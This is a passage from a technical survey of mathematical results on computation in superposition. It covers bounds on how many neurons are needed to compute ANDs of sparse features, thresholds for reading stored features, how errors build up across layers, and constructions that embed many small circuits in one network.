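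Thresholding works only for yes/no features. The two steps above would return 0.7 for a feature whose true value is 0.6. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their Boolean tasks don't fully capture the continuous values in modern models.

### Why every AND can take fewer neurons than a chosen list

The lower bound seems to contradict the universal AND results. A million features have q ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs, so the bound's √(q log₂q) is 4.4 million neurons. For features in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' construction needs only about √m, or 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms and the error ε.

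Both results are correct because they apply to different problems. The universal AND task is a single task that includes every pair in an order fixed in advance, while the lower bound applies to a network that must be adjustable to any order. The table shows how many bits it takes to specify a list of ANDs for 1,000 features.

| Number of ANDs | Bits to choose the pairs | Bits to choose their order |
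|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,400 | 8,530 |
| 249,750 (half of all pairs) | 499,000 | 4.1 million |
| 499,500 (all pairs) | 0 | 8.7 million |

If the list contains every pair, only the order of the ANDs can vary. Changing the order requires no extra neurons in Hänni and colleagues' setting either, because the readouts are outside the layer and can be relabeled. Adler and Shavit's network must instead deliver its outputs in a code that the next layer is already set up to read, so its weights must assign each output to its place in that code.

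Rounding the readout to 0 or 1 removes any error below one half, so Shi and colleagues reject the idea that the difference arises because one construction gives exact outputs and the other approximate ones.

Adler and Shavit also prove a weaker bound for lists whose order doesn't matter. If the list contains at most half of all pairs and the network is wrong on less than one eighth of the test inputs, the network needs at least on the order of q bits. This bound lacks the logarithm, but it still implies that the number of outputs can't grow faster than n² at fixed depth and precision.

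The next table compares the published widths, leaving out constant factors. The first three rows are from Hänni and colleagues, and the last two are from Adler and Shavit.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Every AND of m plain features | log⁸m/ε² is enough | Fixed k |
| Every AND of m superposed features | √m/ε² is enough, up to logarithms | Fixed k |
| A deep circuit with m features in each layer | m^(2/3)k² is enough, up to logarithms | Correct on nearly all inputs |
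| Any ordered list of q ANDs | √q log q is enough | At most two active features |
| Any ordered list of q ANDs | √(q log q) is necessary | Fixed depth and precision |

The last three rows concern tasks that someone can choose freely, and their results are consistent. A layer of the deep circuit computes m chosen functions, and m^(2/3) is larger than √(m log m) when m is large. Only the first two rows fall below the bound, because their task is fixed.

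### What fixed depth and precision contribute

The counting argument sets a minimum number of parameter bits, and it sets a minimum number of neurons only if depth and precision are fixed. A network with 100 layers can hold as many bits as a single layer ten times as wide. With unlimited precision, one weight could hold the whole description of the task, so the argument would imply no minimum width.

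Li and colleagues give an extreme example of what high precision can do for the fixed task of computing every AND. Number the features from 1 to m, and suppose that exactly k are active. Form a polynomial by multiplying together (y − i)² for every active feature i. If features 3 and 5 are active, this is

(y − 3)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 16y³ + 94y² − 240y + 225.

At y = i, the polynomial equals 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it isn't. The values at i and j therefore sum to 0 only if both features are active. This sum is a linear function of the coefficients, so a threshold unit can compute the AND of any pair from them. The network has to store only 2k numbers, here −16, 94, −240 and 225, regardless of how many features there are.

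The coefficients grow quickly. With two active features out of a million, the last one can approach 10²⁴, while the threshold unit must still detect a difference of 1. Storing that coefficient exactly takes about 80 bits. Li and colleagues also count only the stored numbers, although each AND still has its own threshold unit. A count of dimensions therefore means little without a limit on precision.

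### Does the bound limit pruning and distillation?

Adler and Shavit conclude that their bound limits how far pruning (removing weights) or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate the original) can shrink a model while preserving its expressibility. This follows directly, because expressibility here means the range of tasks that a network design can perform. But people usually prune or distil one trained model, which computes one particular function. As Shi and colleagues point out, a single function can have an implementation much smaller than the bound for its family.

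The bound would still be informative if the trained model's function were as arbitrary as a typical member of the family, since nearly all members need almost the full number of bits. For a model that computes a million unrelated ANDs in random order, almost no compression method could get below 18.5 million bits. But if the ANDs follow a pattern, a short rule may replace most of the list. Applying the bound to a real model therefore requires evidence that its features combine without such a pattern.

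The smaller model would also have to keep the outputs in the same order. But a distilled network only needs to match the original's final answers, so it can arrange its internal features in any order. Adler and Shavit concede that their sharpest bounds may overstate the constraints when order doesn't matter.

The bound also requires accuracy on rare inputs. The proof tests every AND equally often, but people usually judge a distilled language model by its average performance on ordinary text. A smaller model could drop many ANDs that rarely matter and still score well. The bound would then apply only to the ANDs it kept.

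Even if all these conditions held, the original model might be far from the limit. Two layers of 4,096 × 4,096 weights at 16 bits hold about 537 million bits. If they compute a million ANDs in arbitrary order, the bound still allows a 29-fold reduction in bits. *Compressed Computation* reports that its small trained network doesn't approach the theoretical limits, because the experiment restricted the number of neurons but allowed plenty of parameters.

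Adler and Shavit sketch a way to extend the argument to language models but do not prove that it works. They imagine training the same network design on many reorderings of a text of r words. If any two sufficiently different reorderings led to clearly different models, the design would need on the order of r log r bits of parameters.

A rough calculation suggests that this condition fails for large models. Repeated words make many reorderings identical, but specifying one still takes about ten bits per word. A trillion words would therefore require 10¹³ bits, while a model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds about 1.1 × 10¹² bits. Many different reorderings must then lead to nearly the same model, so the argument can't show that such a model is too small to compress further.

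## How exactly is the required width known?

The bounds for chosen lists of ANDs leave out constant factors, which matter a great deal at realistic widths. Three papers from 2026 give sharper answers to the narrower question of how wide a layer must be for later neurons to correctly read its stored features, or ANDs of them. Here n counts only the dimensions of the stored code, not the readouts.

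Shi and colleagues point out that the required width depends on the kind of readout, the distribution of the feature values and the permitted error, and that bounds that seem to conflict often rest on different assumptions about these. One difference is whether the readouts must work for every possible set of k active features or only for typical sets.

### Readouts that must work for every set

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider m features, each with a fixed direction and a fixed linear readout. Every reading must be within ε of the true value whenever at most k features are active. They prove that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), and that a width proportional to k² ln m is enough. Sparse optimisation, the method from compressed sensing, needs a width proportional to only k ln(m/k). For a million features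 with ten active, and with all constants set to 1, the three formulas give about 500, 1,400 and 115 dimensions. With 20 active, they give about 1,400, 5,500 and 220.

The k² in the required width comes from the worst sets of k features. For typical sets, overlaps of opposite sign mostly cancel, leaving interference of about √(k/n). But the guarantee also covers sets whose overlaps with a readout all have the same sign. Their interference is about k/√n, which is small only if n is well above k².

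Sparse optimisation avoids this problem by solving for all the features together. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the activations exactly. A false value for one feature would force changes in others to keep the match exact, which usually raises the total.

To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues had to rule out every choice of directions and readouts. They arrange the overlaps in an m × m matrix, where row i shows how strongly the readout for feature i responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the rank of the matrix is at most n. The proof then takes four steps:

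- By a theorem of Alon from 2003, a matrix of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry somewhere else. If n is too small, some entry exceeds ε/k in size.
- A single such entry does little harm, so they apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. Each group must contain two features that interfere by more than ε/k.
- If every group of this size contains an interfering pair, there must be many such pairs overall. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, gives the number. It implies that some readout responds too strongly to at least 2k other features.
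- At least k of these responses have the same sign. Activating those k features produces an error of more than ε.

Two features can have almost the same direction in a model's activations without interfering, because a feature's readout can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example by adding one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout. If both added vectors are three times as long as the original directions, any two features have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each feature has a similarity of only about 0.1 with its own readout. All the readings can still be accurate, because interference comes only from the overlap between one feature's readout and another feature's direction.

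The lower bound also holds if each readout only has to detect whether its feature is on, even with a bias and a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't fix a linear readout that gives an "off" input a reading at least as high as an "on" input. It can still help on average. For two sparse features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues report that a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while no linear readout recovers more than half. But the ReLU readout fails when both features are active, and a guarantee for every set of active features has to cover that case.

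### Typical sets allow many more active features

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for both typical and worst-case sets of active features in the same model. They use the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, but choose the weights mathematically instead of training them. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the network succeeds if its outputs are positive for exactly the active features.

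If each feature is active independently with the same probability, the network succeeds with high probability as long as the average number of active features is well below n/ln m, where n is the number of dimensions and m is the number of features. For this to hold, the features' directions must overlap only slightly and cover all dimensions evenly. If the network must succeed for every set of active features, the limit on how many can be active grows no faster than √n. With 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, n/ln m is about 870 and √n is 100.

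Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the exact worst-case limit for equiangular tight frames, which are sets of directions whose overlaps all have the same size, the smallest possible for that number of features and dimensions. The three arrows at 120 degrees are a simple case. In a frame of 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is +1/7 or −1/7. With k features active, an inactive feature can read as high as k/7, and an active one as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. For k = 3, these are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold can separate them. For k = 4, both are 4/7 and no threshold works. The network therefore handles every set of three features but fails on some set of four. They also show a set of six features that the same code recovers correctly, because its overlaps happen to be favourable.

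For frames with many more features than dimensions, the worst-case limit is about √n/2 active features, where n is the number of dimensions. The result for random directions is much less exact. With 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, the theorem puts the limit somewhere between 4 and 336 active features, with a probability of at least 90%.

Anyone who knows the directions can calculate the exact limit. For each feature, we add its k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. The network can handle every set of k features exactly when, for every feature, this total is less than the squared length of the feature's direction. Checking this takes little more than sorting the overlaps, whereas the corresponding condition in compressed sensing is hard to check.

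### Exact constants for pairwise ANDs

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the width needed to compute ANDs on typical inputs, including the constant factor, in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (also titled *The Ball and the Box*). They used AI tools to check arguments and fill in routine proof steps.

In their model, each feature direction has n independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1/n, so its length is close to 1. Exactly k features are active, chosen at random independently of the directions, and the stored vector is the sum of their directions. The threshold units add the two readings of each pair and all use the same bias.

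An active feature reads as 1 and an inactive one as 0, plus a random error with a standard deviation of about √(k/n). The sum for a pair is therefore about 2, 1 or 0, depending on how many of its features are active. With a bias of 3/2, pairs with one active feature produce the first errors as the width shrinks. There are about km of these pairs, far more than the k²/2 with two active features, and their margin is only ½.

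Li and colleagues' limits of 16k ln m and 8k ln m come from two requirements. One is that the expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero as k and m/k grow. The error in a sum of two readings has a standard deviation of √(2k/n), so it exceeds ½ with a probability of roughly e^(−n/(16k)). For about km pairs, the expected number of errors tends to zero only if n exceeds 16k ln(km), which is close to 16k ln m when ln k is small compared with ln m.

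The other requirement is that all outputs be correct with probability tending to 1. The largest of N independent normal errors is typically about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The highest reading among the active features is therefore about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above 1, and the highest among the inactive ones is about √(2 ln m) above 0. The task includes every pair, so one AND combines these two features, and its sum is the largest of any pair with one active feature. This AND is correct if √(k/n) × (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m)) is below ½, so n must exceed 4k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))². When ln k is small compared with ln m, this is close to 8k ln m.

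A bias of 3/2 gives pairs with one and two active features the same margin, although pairs with one active feature are more numerous and have larger extreme errors. Raising the bias gives them a larger margin. The two margins always add to 1 and must together cover an error of 3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m) standard deviations. The best common bias therefore reduces the required width to k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))², or about 2k ln m. For the expected number of errors, the best bias reduces the constant from 16 to 4.

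The table compares these limits with the widths when m = k⁴, for example 100 active features out of 100 million. The 53 comes from putting m = k⁴ into Li and colleagues' general formula.

| Requirement | Bias | Limit for very large m, in units of k ln m | At m = k⁴, in units of k ln k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong ANDs vanishes | 3/2 | 16 | 80 |
| All ANDs correct with high probability | 3/2 | 8 | 72 |
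| Expected number of wrong ANDs vanishes | Best | 4 | 53 |
| All ANDs correct with high probability | Best | 2 | 50 |
| All single features correct with high probability | Best | 2 | 18 |

The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 are poor approximations at realistic sizes. At m = k⁴, the best bias needs 50k ln k dimensions, which is 12.5k ln m rather than 2k ln m. Even at m = k⁶⁴, which would mean 10⁶⁴ features in total with ten active, the formula gives 3.8k ln m.

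At m = k⁴, reading the ANDs directly takes almost three times as many dimensions as reading single features. A single bias for the ANDs has to separate the sum of the two lowest active readings from the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readings, so three extreme active readings count against it, compared with one when reading a single feature. A decoder that first identified which features were on and then computed exact ANDs would need only 18k ln k dimensions, but also another layer.

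### Why errors come in clusters

The two requirements differ because pairs share readings. We can plot each pair with one active feature as a point, with the error in the active feature's reading on the horizontal axis and the error in the inactive feature's reading on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations. The AND fails when the two errors add up to more than the margin, which puts the point beyond a diagonal line.

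There are k active readings and m − k inactive ones, and each point combines one of each, so the points form a grid with k columns and m − k rows. The grid typically fits in a rectangle that extends √(2 ln k) to each side of the centre and √(2 ln m) above and below it. If each of the N pairs had its own independent errors, the points would instead form a round cloud with a radius of about √(2 ln N). The rectangle lies inside this disc, so the diagonal line can miss the rectangle and still cut through the disc.

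For all outputs to be correct, the line only has to clear the rectangle. Keeping the expected number of errors low requires it to clear the whole disc, because that number is the sum of the error probabilities of all the pairs, whether or not they share readings. The extra errors come from the rare inputs on which one active feature's column lies far outside the rectangle. If one input in a million caused a billion errors and the others caused none, the average would be 1,000 errors per input.

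When ln m is close to ln k, the rectangle is nearly a square. Its corner then touches the disc where the diagonal line would, and meeting all four AND requirements takes 32k ln k dimensions.

The gap also depends on which ANDs the network computes. If no two pairs share a feature, both requirements need the same width. Li and colleagues consider lists in which each active feature has a separate set of D inactive partners. For these lists, sharing reduces the width needed for full correctness only if D is larger than k.

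### How sharp are the thresholds in practice?

Li and colleagues tested their formulas by simulation, without building the networks. Given the length of the stored vector, all the readings follow a simple known distribution, and only the extreme ones determine whether an output is wrong. So the simulation only has to draw the k active readings and a few extreme inactive ones, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the width or the number of features. Each draw represents new random directions and a new set of active features.

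The next table shows results for k = 1,024 and m = k⁴, or about a trillion features, with a near-optimal bias. Each row is based on 4,096 draws, but the expected number of errors comes from an exact formula.

| Width | Draws with all outputs correct | Expected number of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 273,387 | 15% | 427 |
| 328,064 | 83% | 6.7 |
| 369,072 | 97% | 0.33 |
| 410,081 | 99.8% | 0.018 |

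The threshold 50k ln k is about 355,000 here, which is in the upper part of a gradual transition. Li and colleagues also derived a formula for the shape of this transition. At the smallest width in the table, it predicts a success rate of 15.4%, and they observed 15.5%. Success also depends heavily on the bias. At a width of 369,072, the near-optimal bias succeeded on 3,984 draws, while a bias of 3/2 succeeded on only two.

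Average accuracy would hide these failures. At the smallest width, 85% of draws had at least one wrong output, but on average only about 7 in 10²² outputs were wrong. The average fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero whenever n grows faster than k, regardless of the number of features.

In the most extreme simulation, Li and colleagues set m to k⁶⁴, the bias to 3/2, and the width to 1.5 times the threshold for full correctness. All 4,096 draws were correct, although the expected number of errors per draw was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. If fewer than one draw in a thousand fails, a failing draw must contain more than 10²² errors on average.

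No real network has that many features, but a milder version of the problem appears at m = k⁴. At a width of 369,072, Li and colleagues estimated an average of 0.063 errors from their draws, with a standard error of 0.011. The exact value is 0.33, about five times as large. The estimate looked precise because the draws included too few of the rare cases that produce most of the errors.

These thresholds apply to sets chosen without knowledge of the directions. Li and colleagues prove that a network with a bias of 3/2 needs a width on the order of k² ln m to be correct on every set, which is about k times these thresholds. A network wide enough for typical sets therefore almost certainly fails on at least one set.

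### Learned directions, correlated features and more layers

Li and colleagues show that the constant 16 also holds for some other random directions, such as those chosen by coin tosses, but it isn't known whether the constant 8 does. The directions in trained networks aren't random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of learned directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find feature directions in a model's activations. In every set, linear readouts with a threshold stopped being able to guarantee recovery of every feature at 4 to 40 fewer active features than with the same number of random directions in the same dimension. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had almost as little interference as random directions, so the difference seems to come from what the model had learned. These are worst-case results,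 and don't show how often readouts fail on ordinary text.

The theorems on typical inputs also assume that features are active independently, or that all sets of k features are equally likely. In text, features such as "is written in French" and "mentions Paris" often occur together. If features that interfere with the same readout tend to be active together, the required width could rise towards the worst case of about k². But training might give co-occurring features directions that interfere less. None of the three papers determines the width for correlated features.

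A layer may also store active features that a given group of ANDs doesn't use. Li and colleagues show that these add to the interference even if they are independent of the features being read. If the ANDs use only a quarter of the active features, the required width is four times as large.

Exact thresholds exist only for a single layer of ANDs. The results must also be stored if the next layer is to use them, and k active features produce k(k − 1)/2 active ANDs, or 523,776 in the example with 1,024 active features. Li and colleagues' formula gives about 130 million dimensions for storing every AND in superposition and reading it back, compared with about 400,000 for the original features. For circuits with many layers, they prove only that a certain width is sufficient, by adding up the error probabilities of all the individual readings. An exact result would have to account for how clustered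 errors in one layer affect the next.

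## What happens to errors when computations are stacked in layers?

In a deep network, each layer's slightly wrong outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the errors can grow. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the AND of two features. If both inputs are 1.01 instead of 1, it outputs 1.02. Feeding two such outputs into another AND gives 1.04, and if the error keeps doubling this way, the result after six layers is 1.64. The error also doubles when the AND should be false, since inputs of 1.01 and 0.01 give 0.02 instead of 0.

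Superposition makes this worse, because each neuron is used in many computations and collects errors from all of them. A computation that isn't in use has activations close to zero, but its weights are still in the network and pass on any small errors they receive. Linsefors and Bushnaq calculate that if T small circuits of width d share n neurons, the typical error grows by a factor of about √(Td/n) per layer unless something suppresses it. In superposition, Td is larger than n, so this factor is above 1. If Td is ten times n, an error of 0.01 grows to about 1 in four layers.

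An error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. In Li and colleagues' model of pairwise ANDs, the stored vector has a length of about √k. Adding a vector of length 1 in a random direction hardly changes any reading. But one of about the same length is enough to flip the AND closest to failing if it points along that AND's readout direction.

### Rounding between layers

If all values are 0 or 1, the network can remove small errors by rounding. Adler and Shavit do this with two ReLU steps, so any number of their networks can be stacked. Hänni and colleagues alternate the layers that compute ANDs with separate correction layers.

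A correction layer has fewer neurons than features, so it can't round each feature on its own neuron. Instead, it rounds sums of features:

- Each feature gets a random set of about √(n/k) neurons, and a random sign (+1 or −1) for each neuron in the set.
- The layer reads every feature from the incoming activations, multiplies the reading by these signs, and adds the results to the neurons in the feature's set. A single weight matrix does all of this.
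- Each neuron's total then passes through a staircase function that rounds it to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

With exact readings, every total would be a whole number, because active features contribute +1 or −1 and inactive ones contribute 0. Rounding restores the correct total whenever the errors at a neuron add up to less than ⅓. The staircase function that does the rounding consists of four steps such as 3(ReLU(x − ⅓) − ReLU(x − ⅔)), which is 0 up to ⅓ and 1 from ⅔ onwards. It uses eight ReLUs for each total, which changes the width by only a constant factor.

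The limit of n^1.5 features arises in the same way as for the universal AND with superposed inputs. For fixed k, each neuron serves about m/√n features, and the errors in reading them add up to about √m/n^0.75. This total stays small only while m is below about n^1.5.

More generally, with n neurons and m features, the layer tolerates reading errors of up to about n^0.25/√m and leaves errors of about 1/√n. With 10,000 neurons, it leaves errors of about 0.01. For 100,000 features, it tolerates errors of about 0.03, so the AND layer in between can add some error. For a million features, it tolerates only 0.01, which leaves no room for new error. Borobia and colleagues also attribute the n^1.5 scale to this tolerance.

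A network of width n that alternates the two kinds of layer can emulate a Boolean circuit with about n^1.5 gates per layer, each with at most two inputs. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit, whose depth can grow like any fixed power of m. At most k values may be 1 in any layer of the circuit, so it can't, for example, compute the NOT of many rare features, since nearly all of the outputs would be 1 at once. The network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

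Correction layers take up half of the network's depth and, like Adler and Shavit's two steps, don't work for continuous values. *Rotations in superposition* (2025), a follow-up to Linsefors and Bushnaq's work, points out that to correct an angle, for example, the network would have to limit it to a fixed set of allowed values.

### How complete is the proof?

In a paper presented at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Hänni and colleagues sketch the proof of their theorem on deep circuits in a few sentences. One network layer can approximate each layer of the circuit, but the errors could grow exponentially from layer to layer, so a correction layer after each step prevents this.

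The appendix covers the correction layer in much more detail, including the estimates above, but the argument breaks off mid-sentence and a second version follows. The appendix on AND layers relies on an inductive argument that it doesn't include. Another part contains unfinished notes, one of which requires an expected value of 1 in a case where the AND is 0.

An AND layer produces errors of about k/√n, since up to about k² pairs can be active. According to the appendix, the correction layer tolerates errors of up to about n^0.25/(√m k^0.25). The AND layer's errors are within this tolerance if n is above about m^(2/3)k^(5/3), and the theorem's width of m^(2/3)k² satisfies this. The result is therefore probably correct. But Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni overstated its status when they called it a formal proof for circuits of arbitrary depth in a July 2024 update to *Toward A Mathematical Framework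 for Computation in Superposition*.

### Embedding whole circuits

Some computations use continuous values or take several steps that belong together. In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a framework for these computations. They embed T small networks, rather than single ANDs, in a large network. The small networks perform unrelated tasks, and the large network can perform all of them provided that only z small networks receive a nonzero input at a time.

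Bushnaq and Mendel's large network has a residual stream, a shared list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Each small network uses its own random directions in this stream. Each neuron in a small network also has several copies in the large network, and averaging them recovers its value. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the large network needs about zT times as many parameters as one small network, up to logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit would therefore grow with the number of weights instead of the number of neurons.

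Bushnaq and Mendel's calculation works for one layer but not for several. They assumed that the activations entering a layer were correct apart from a small error, and worked out how the correct parts interfere with each other, but left out what the layer's weights do to the error. To write results back into the residual stream, the network reads and adds up the outputs of all T circuits, including the inactive ones. Each inactive circuit contributes a little noise, and the next layer's weights spread the combined noise of all T circuits further.

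Linsefors found that this noise grows too much from layer to layer. In August 2025, a note was added to Bushnaq and Mendel's post to acknowledge that some of the mathematics was wrong, though the main conclusions changed little.

### The repaired construction

Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version in June 2025. It has no residual stream, only a stack of layers with n neurons each. Each of the T circuits has the same number of layers as the large network and d neurons per layer. The weights between two layers are

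W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

For each circuit, U reads the circuit's d values from the previous layer's n activations, the circuit's d × d weight matrix w multiplies them, and E copies each of the d results to S neurons of the large network. The next layer's U averages these S neurons to recover the result. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one n × n matrix per circuit, and the layer's weight matrix is the sum of these matrices.

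Neurons from the same circuit are often active together, so they must not share any of the large network's neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore divide the large network's n neurons into d groups and assign the first neuron of every circuit to the first group, the second to the second, and so on. Within a group, any two circuits may have at most one neuron in common, so an active circuit can shift another circuit's reading by at most 1/S of the active circuit's value. E contains no negative numbers, so copying a result never changes its sign, and the ReLUs act on it as they would in the original circuit.

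To find suitable sets of S neurons, they number the neurons in a group and choose evenly spaced ones. With S = 3, a spacing of 5 gives the set {0, 5, 10}, and a spacing of 7 gives {0, 7, 14}. These sets share only neuron 0, because the smallest positive multiple of both 5 and 7 is 35, which is too large to be in either set.

In general, an allowed distance is a power of S times a number whose prime factors are all larger than S. Multiplying two different allowed distances by numbers below S never gives the same result, so sets with different distances share at most one neuron. Sets with the same distance start at different positions, chosen so that the sets don't overlap.

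The rule limits how many circuits fit. Any two neurons in a group can appear together in only one set, so there can be at most (n/d)(n/d − 1)/(S(S − 1)) sets. With 250 neurons per group and S = 6, the limit is 2,075 sets, and the method based on prime numbers produces 557.

Finally, Linsefors and Bushnaq randomly reassign the sets to circuits in every layer. Otherwise, circuits that shared a neuron in one layer would also share one in the next. An active circuit would cause errors in the circuits it overlaps with, and those errors would feed straight back into it. They noticed this problem only when they wrote the construction as code.

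### Three sources of error

The error calculation assumes that at most z circuits are active on any input and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Inactive circuits must also have activations of exactly 0, and small errors in their inputs must leave them at 0. *Rotations in superposition* adds the assumption that active circuits don't amplify errors relative to their signal, and notes that the earlier version needed it too. A circuit that copies a yes/no value with ReLU(2x − 1) violates this assumption because it doubles any error in an active value at each layer.

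The overlap error arises because circuits share neurons. Each circuit uses S of the n/d neurons in a group, so the chance that two given circuits share one is about S²d/n. If they do, each reading picks up 1/S of the other circuit's value. The average squared error is therefore (S²d/n) × (1/S²), or d/n, times the square of that value. If z circuits are active with values of magnitude about 1, the typical error is √(zd/n) in an inactive circuit and √((z − 1)d/n) in an active one, because only the other z − 1 active circuits contribute to its error.

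S cancels out of the typical error but still affects the worst case. If all z active circuits share a neuron with the same inactive circuit, the inactive circuit's reading can be off by up to z/S, so S should be well above z.

The propagation error comes from errors in the previous layer. It first appears in layer 2, because the inputs can be arranged so that layer 1 starts without errors. Nearly all T circuits are inactive, but by layer 2 their readings are off by about √(zd/n). Their weights pass these errors on, and a fraction d/n of each squared error reaches any given active circuit. The T contributions add up to a squared error of T × (zd/n) × (d/n), or zTd²/n².

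Propagation error is noise that leaks from active circuits into inactive ones and returns to the active circuits one layer later. In an active circuit, the squared propagation error is about Td/n times the squared overlap error. This factor is above 1 whenever the network is in superposition, so propagation error dominates from layer 2 onwards.

Noise doesn't accumulate in inactive circuits, because neurons that serve only inactive circuits return to 0 in every layer. Errors persist in active circuits, and each layer adds about the same amount of new, roughly independent noise, so the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is about √((l − 1)zTd²/n²).

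The third source, the ReLU activation error, occurs when noise wrongly switches a neuron on or off. It adds nothing to the estimate because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and the other two terms already assume that all the noise in an active circuit's neurons passes through the ReLU.

The next table gives the leading error for 10,000 circuits of width 10 in a network of width 10,000, with two circuits active and all unstated constants set to 1. The last column shows what would happen if noise could pass through every neuron.

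| Layer | Active circuits | Inactive circuits | If every neuron passes noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 4.5 |

In *Rotations in superposition*, the formula for active circuits also includes the overlap error, which adds about (z − 1)d/n to the squared error in every layer. This correction is small in wide networks but was noticeable in the small networks used to test the theory.

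### Why each circuit should use few neurons

The second and last columns differ because the ReLU is flat below zero. A neuron whose input is well below zero still outputs zero when a small amount of noise is added. Noise can then pass only through the neurons that serve an active circuit, which number at most zdS. With S = 6, this limit is 120 of the 10,000 neurons in the example.

Some circuits don't block noise on their own. For instance, a circuit that rotates a vector also rotates any small error that enters while the circuit is inactive, and passes the error on. *Rotations in superposition* solves this by giving each circuit a yes/no value that switches the rotation on. Two ReLUs keep this value at 0 or 1 as long as its error stays below ¼.

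The protection fails if the noise becomes large enough to switch on neurons that should be off. These neurons let more noise through, which switches on still more neurons. The formulas above don't cover this runaway growth, which occurred when the theory was tested in code.

A neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets through noise from all the other circuits that use it. If each circuit used a large share of a layer's neurons, a few active circuits would let noise through nearly the whole layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore expect circuits to use few neurons in almost any network that computes in superposition over several layers, although they haven't proved this.

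Many neurons can still be on at once, because two neurons can together block small amounts of noise even when both are on. They do this by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat above 1 as well as below 0.

### How many circuits fit

The typical error in an active circuit stays below the signal only if T is below about n²/(zd²). Making every circuit work on every input is harder, because there are up to about T^z possible sets of active circuits, and the largest error across them is about √(z ln T) times the typical one, ignoring constants. This lowers the limit on T to roughly n²/(z²d²), up to logarithms.

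Each circuit has d² weights per layer, so all the circuits together can have at most about n²/z² weights per layer, compared with n² in the large network. The repaired construction therefore supports Bushnaq and Mendel's conclusion that capacity grows with the number of weights. If storing the circuits' values were the only limit, far more circuits would fit. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that a layer of width 10,000 could store the values of about 10²⁶ circuits of width 10 when two of the circuits are active.

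For the same width and circuits, the formula n²/(z²d²) gives 250,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. Including the logarithm that the formula omits reduces this to about 25,000, even if we let the largest error be as big as the signal. If the largest error must stay below ¼ in layer 2, only about 2,000 circuits fit. The formula also omits the factor l − 1. With that factor included, only about 600 circuits fit if the largest error must stay below ¼ in layer 5, which is fewer than without sharing neurons. These figures are rough because we set the constants to 1.

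For wide networks, a limit of n² features is still much higher than the n^1.5 of Hänni and colleagues' correction layers. A rough calculation suggests that the difference comes from how many neurons each feature uses. If each of the m features uses A of the n neurons, each neuron serves about mA/n features. With typical reading errors of 1/√n, the noise in each neuron is about √(mA)/n, which stays small while m is below n²/A. Hänni and colleagues use about √n neurons per feature when k is fixed, which gives n^1.5. Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction uses a much smaller number, S, which gives a limit close to n². However, using fewer neurons makes the worst errors larger, because a single shared neuron shifts a reading by 1/S instead of about 1/√n.

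### One circuit at a time, without errors

If only one circuit is active at a time, a network can avoid errors entirely. In *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), Gibson shows how to fit n²/d² circuits into a network only slightly wider than n.

Gibson divides n neurons into n/d blocks of d neurons, and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, i and j. There are (n/d)² such pairs, one for each circuit. The input goes into block i, and some extra neurons hold labels for i and j. The computation then moves back and forth between the two blocks:

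- The weights from block i to block j are the first layer of the circuit. Block i also sends signals to all the other blocks, but the label for j gives those blocks a large negative input, so their ReLUs output exactly 0.
- Block j now holds the result of the circuit's first layer. In the next layer of the network, the weights from block j to block i are the circuit's second layer, and the label for i silences the other blocks.

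Each pair of blocks has its own d × d weights in every layer, so the circuits share only neurons, not these weights. The network needs two extra layers, one to move the input into the right block and one to move the output to a fixed position.

The labels need few extra neurons. The label that silences all blocks except one only has to give that block's number in binary. The label for the block that sends the data needs one neuron for every possible block, because it also supplies the circuit's biases. The two labels swap formats at each step. The total width is n + n/d + log₂(n/d), rounded up. With n = 1,024 and d = 8, a network of width 1,159 holds 16,384 circuits, but it would have room for only 144 if each circuit had its own neurons.

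Gibson prefers constructions without errors because a network's layers can greatly amplify small errors, which makes it hard to get concrete numbers from formulas that ignore constants. An alternative would be a construction that works perfectly with a known probability and otherwise fails completely.

The construction doesn't extend directly to two active circuits. If one uses blocks i and j and the other uses blocks i′ and j′, all four blocks must stay on. Data from block i would then also reach block j′ through the weights of a third circuit, where it would mix with the data from block i′.

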